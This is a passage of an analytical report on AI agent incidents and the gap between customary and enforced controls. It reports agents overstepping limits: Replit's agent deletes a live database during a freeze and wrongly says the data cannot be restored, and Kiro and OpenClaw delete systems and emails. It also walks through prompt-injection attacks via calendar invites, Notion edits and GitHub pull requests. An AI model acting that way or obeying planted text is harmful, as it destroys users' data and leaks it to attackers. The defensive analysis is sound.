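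The remaining explanation is that people describe how they would like to review rather than how they do. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labeled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. This differed from what they had said they would do.

People merged agents' security-related pull requests about as often whether or not a scanner found a weakness in them. If reviewers were as strict as their survey answers suggest, they should have merged fewer of the flagged requests, unless most of the scanner's warnings were false alarms. Silent checking can't fully explain this result, because a reviewer who finds a fault without commenting on it can still refuse to merge the request.

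## Incident reports: familiar forms that hid new risks

Security researchers have shown that calendar invitations, document edits and pull requests can do harm before anyone approves them. In other incidents, users relied on a rule that people normally follow with one another, such as "ask me first", but no software enforced it on the agent. The best-known of these incidents are accidents in which people lost data or customers lost a service.

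### Invitations nobody had accepted

Google Calendar can display a meeting invitation before the recipient responds, although most people assume that nothing happens until they answer. When the user then asks Google's assistant, Gemini, about the coming week, it reads the text of the invitation along with the other events. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that an instruction planted in an invitation could take over the assistant when it read that text.

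In the researchers' demonstrations, Gemini deleted other events, started a video call, passed on email subject lines and opened the windows of a flat. They used only their own accounts and devices. They rated 10 of the 14 threats they studied as high risk or worse, on a scale adapted from car security.

How easily a stranger could do this depends on a calendar setting, which can show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. In Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), Google's Andy Wen says the researchers had changed the default setting. The researchers reply that some of their attacks arrived in an email subject or a document title instead of an invitation, and that some attackers, such as a colleague or a former friend, would be known senders.

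Google heard about the problem in February 2025. In a statement that Nassi and colleagues published in full, the company said it had added filters for planted instructions, better detection of unsafe links, and confirmations for risky operations on a user's data or devices. Nassi and colleagues estimate that a combination of defences would reduce every threat to medium risk or lower. They made this estimate by rescoring the threats and did not test it by attacking an improved system.

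In 2026 the security firm Miggo found an attack on Gemini that, according to Android Authority, worked despite the changes Google had made after the 2025 research. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes how a calendar invitation made Gemini summarise the user's private meetings in a new event that the attacker could read, while giving the user a harmless answer. Either Gemini could create an event without the user's confirmation, or the attack bypassed that step. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

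A purpose-built rule that kept unanswered invitations out of everything the assistant reads could have stopped the attacks that came by invitation. An invitation would again do nothing until its recipient replied. Confirmations would help less unless they showed the new event's description and guests, and the user read those details. Neither measure would stop every attack, because people also accept meetings from senders who turn out to be hostile.

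### An edit saved before the question

Rejecting an edit that a program proposes doesn't always leave everything as it was, though people assume it does. *Notion AI*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes such a case in Notion, a program for shared documents with a built-in assistant. The firm asked the assistant to update a hiring tracker from a CV that contained a planted instruction.

In the demonstration, the assistant made a harmful edit, and Notion warned the user about an outside website and asked for approval. But Notion had already saved the edit, which had caused the user's browser to send the tracker's contents, including salary expectations and feedback on candidates, to that website. Refusing approval therefore would not have prevented the leak.

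PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. The report was closed as "Not Applicable" five days later. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026, and Notion deployed a fix that night. Nobody at Notion seems to have seen the report before then.

This failure is hard to blame on familiarity alone, because the warning about the website was a permission prompt and also came too late. A different type of purpose-built control would have worked. PromptArmor recommended that Notion's software block content from outside sites until the user approves it. Notion now lists user approval for suspicious links among its safeguards, and warns that no system protects perfectly against every attack.

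PromptArmor also found that Notion's email assistant could leak data through an unsent draft, because the program loaded outside content when it displayed the draft. The exposure was smaller, since the assistant seemed to read only the documents the user named. The rule that a draft does nothing until someone sends it holds only if the mail program doesn't contact outside servers while displaying the draft. Notion confirmed a fix for document edits, but PromptArmor doesn't report one for drafts.

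### A pull request that everyone could read

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how an agent can leak private data just by opening a pull request, which programmers think of as a proposal that doesn't change the project until someone merges it.

The security company set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected an agent to all of them through GitHub's official connector. Anyone can report a problem in a public repository, and one such report contained a planted instruction. When the user asked the agent to look through the open reports, it also read the private repositories and put what it found into a public pull request. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the account owner's plan to move to South America, and a salary.

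The agent had proposed adding these details to the project's readme file. heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that they never got into that file but were visible to everyone in the pull request. The owner could have rejected the change, but only after the pull request had made the details public.

Nobody issued a patch in response to the demonstration. Invariant Labs said the connector's code was not at fault and GitHub could not solve the problem alone, since it would affect any agent that used the connector this way. Invariant Labs recommended continuous monitoring and tighter permissions, including a rule limiting each agent to one repository per session.

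By default, the agent's app, Claude Desktop, asks users to confirm each action, so a careful user could have stopped the leak. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers suspect that many people choose "always allow". They give no figure, but their suspicion seems reasonable because most Claude Code users have turned off at least some of its prompts.

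The one-repository rule would have stopped the leak even if nobody was paying attention, because an agent that had opened the public repository could not have opened a private one. It would also hinder a developer who wants to copy a fix between projects. Invariant Labs sells software that applies such rules, so it has an interest in recommending them. Still, a developer could get much of the same protection by giving the agent a login with access to only one repository.

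### Customs and enforced rules

Engineers often have a password that would let them delete a live database, but they don't use it without asking someone. They know the custom, understand why it exists, and would be in trouble if they broke it. A custom holds because people choose to follow it, whereas software blocks any action that would break an enforced rule. A team can work for years without finding out which of its rules are customs, because the two kinds look the same as long as everyone follows them.

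An instruction to an agent is also only a custom, however firmly the user words it. Wang and colleagues make this point about the plain-language rule files that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor read. The model has to interpret the rules itself, and prompt injection may already have compromised its judgment. Wang and colleagues consider writing such rules no better than asking the agent to promise to behave.

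So purpose-built controls can be customs, and familiar workflows can be enforced.

| | Custom | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar workflow | Telling an assistant to ask before deleting anything | A pull request that the agent's account has no right to merge |
| Purpose-built control | A file of written rules that the model interprets | A gateway that holds back a connection until someone approves it |

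Following a custom nearly always is not enough when an agent takes many actions. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), the engineer Shyamal Anadkat warns that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the steps are independent, it completes all 20 without an error only 36% of the time (0.95^20). By the same arithmetic, an agent that followed an "ask first" rule for 99.9% of its actions would have a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 actions. In practice, failures tend to cluster, because an agent that has lost an instruction will keep ignoring it.

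### A code freeze that froze nothing

During a code freeze, a team agrees not to change its live software. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, declared a "code and action freeze" while trying out an agent from the coding company Replit. He took this to mean that the agent would change nothing without his approval.

Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. It also said that it had panicked, an explanation that deserves little weight because it had just been wrong about the recovery.

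Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live data during development work. The sandbox was a purpose-built control, but someone had set its limits too wide.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced a planning-only mode, in which users can talk through changes without risking their code, and better tools for restoring data. Replit also began automatically separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically", as Masad told users, according to Tom's Hardware.

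According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but cannot modify the live one. For most apps, it reads live data only through a read-only copy. This enforced rule would have stopped the deletion without any help from Lemkin.

A smaller risk remains when the user publishes the app, because if the agent has removed a column from the development database, publishing removes it from the live database too. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves. The data's safety then depends again on the user reading a prompt carefully. According to the documentation, some apps use another company's database, which Replit's restriction presumably doesn't protect.

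### The second approval that nobody required

Engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, normally need a second person's approval before they change a live system. In mid-December 2025, some of them let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes without that approval. This account comes from the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026), which is based on four people familiar with the matter.

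Those people said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The system, which lets customers explore their AWS costs, was down for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as extensions of their users and gave the tools the same permissions.

Amazon disputes much of this. It blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a live environment, according to TechTarget.

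The two accounts agree on the permissions, which matter most here. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and is right that the role would have allowed a person to do the same damage. But an agent using an engineer's permissions gets the engineer's access without the engineer's hesitation. A person about to delete a live system would probably have stopped to ask a colleague, and the company seems to have relied on that.

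Kiro's default prompts, a purpose-built control, did not prevent the outage. One senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the outage, as would software that blocked the deletion until a second person approved it.

Afterwards Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", along with other safeguards and staff training. This may have turned the custom into an enforced rule, or Amazon may only have told staff to follow it. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access by an agent.

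### An instruction that got lost

Summer Yue's lost emails are the simplest example of a custom that failed. She had told OpenClaw to wait for her approval. A human assistant who had agreed to wait would not have forgotten because the inbox was large, but OpenClaw did. Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation that the real inbox was so big that it "triggered compaction". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the software shortens earlier text when a long session fills the space that a model can read at once, and in this case the shortened version left out her instruction.

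Yue had therefore learned little from weeks of success on a small test inbox, because the test never filled that space. She called it a "rookie mistake".

Her attempts to stop the agent failed too. Her screenshot shows four messages from 6:00 to 6:03 pm, the last in capitals, while the agent went on deleting. A stop message is another instruction that the model may or may not follow. Ending the program on the computer itself worked. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready* says it deleted hundreds of emails. The TechRadar article compares the instruction to a "linguistic child's lock".

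Yue does not mention any later change to OpenClaw in her posts. One enforced limit, easy to describe though not always easy to set up, would have been to let the agent read and label messages but not delete them. It could then have labeled messages for deletion, and Yue could have deleted them herself. This would have given deletion the draft stage it normally lacks. A permission prompt would also have held back the first deletion, provided that ordinary software, not the model, controlled when the prompt appeared. But with hundreds of deletions to confirm, she might soon have clicked "always allow".

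### Would separate accounts have helped?

In most of these cases the agent had the user's own access, as in the plugin model that OpenClaw Secure Implementation advises against. The table gives estimates of what would have happened if each agent had used separate accounts with only the access it needed.

| Case | Would separate, limited accounts have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|
| Gemini | Mostly; the assistant would still read planted text, but could not reach private meetings or household devices |
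| Notion | Probably not; the assistant needed the hiring tracker for its task |
| GitHub | Yes, if the account could not read the private repositories |
| Replit | Yes, if the account could not change live data |
| Amazon | Yes, if the account could not delete the environment |
| OpenClaw | Yes, if the operator forwarded messages instead of opening the inbox |

The incidents are therefore poor evidence against the coworker strategy as the guide describes it. They support its advice about identity but not its claim that people supervise familiar things more safely, since Lemkin's familiarity with code freezes didn't protect the database.

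Limiting access also makes an assistant less useful. Yue wanted help with a huge inbox, and an assistant that sees only the messages she forwards could not have given it. Many users in her position will grant access to the whole inbox, so the tools need enforced limits that still let the agent do the job.

### What incident reports cannot show

Checkpoints that work are rarely reported. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant Goldman interviewed, had a client who wanted to automate messages to investors. The agent wrote good drafts but could not detect when a funder was losing interest, so a person had to decide whether to send each one. People must make decisions like that thousands of times a day, and this one is on record only because a reporter was asking about something else.

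Incident counts are little help in judging which checkpoint is safer unless we also know how many approvals did no harm. Suppose people approve a million email drafts and 10,000 database changes in a month, and one draft in 100,000 and one database change in 2,000 causes harm. That makes ten harmful drafts and five harmful database changes. Drafts look twice as bad, although each database change is 50 times as risky. If the press hears about all five harmful database changes but only one of the harmful drafts, database changes will look worse, even though the checkpoints haven't changed.

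The press is also more likely to hear about some people's accidents than others'. A shop owner whose agent deletes their inbox will probably tell only a few friends, but Yue works on AI alignment at Meta, which made her accident a better story, and Lemkin posted about his as it happened.

The leaks above are all demonstrations, while the broken customs are all accidents. This may also be because leaks are harder to notice. A deleted database is obvious to its owner, but a hiring tracker looks the same after it has leaked. Wen told Wired in 2025 that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare" and that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws in Gemini. He may well have been right at the time, but Google has an interest in saying so, and victims of a quiet leak would not have known to report it. The security firms have the opposite interest, since several sell protection against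 the attacks they publish.

Companies and reporters can also disagree about whether AI caused an incident. Fortune (2026) reports that after outages on Amazon's shopping site in early 2026, internal documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". But in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company also said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A researcher could reasonably count this as an AI incident or a human one. No checkpoint on the agent's actions would have caught it, because the agent only gave advice.

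The demonstrations also didn't test whether real users would be fooled, because the researchers played both attacker and user. It is plausible that real users would assume an unanswered invitation or an unsaved edit is harmless, but this is an inference. A survey could check it by asking people what an assistant can do with an invitation they haven't answered.

A single case is much better evidence about how a system is built than about how often it fails. One demonstration is enough to disprove the claim that a pull request reveals nothing until someone merges it. To learn how often reviewers catch an agent's mistakes, researchers would also need the cases where reviewers rejected the agent's work, and those rarely become public. Most people, for example, heard that the matplotlib maintainer had turned down an agent's pull request only because the agent then published an attack on him.
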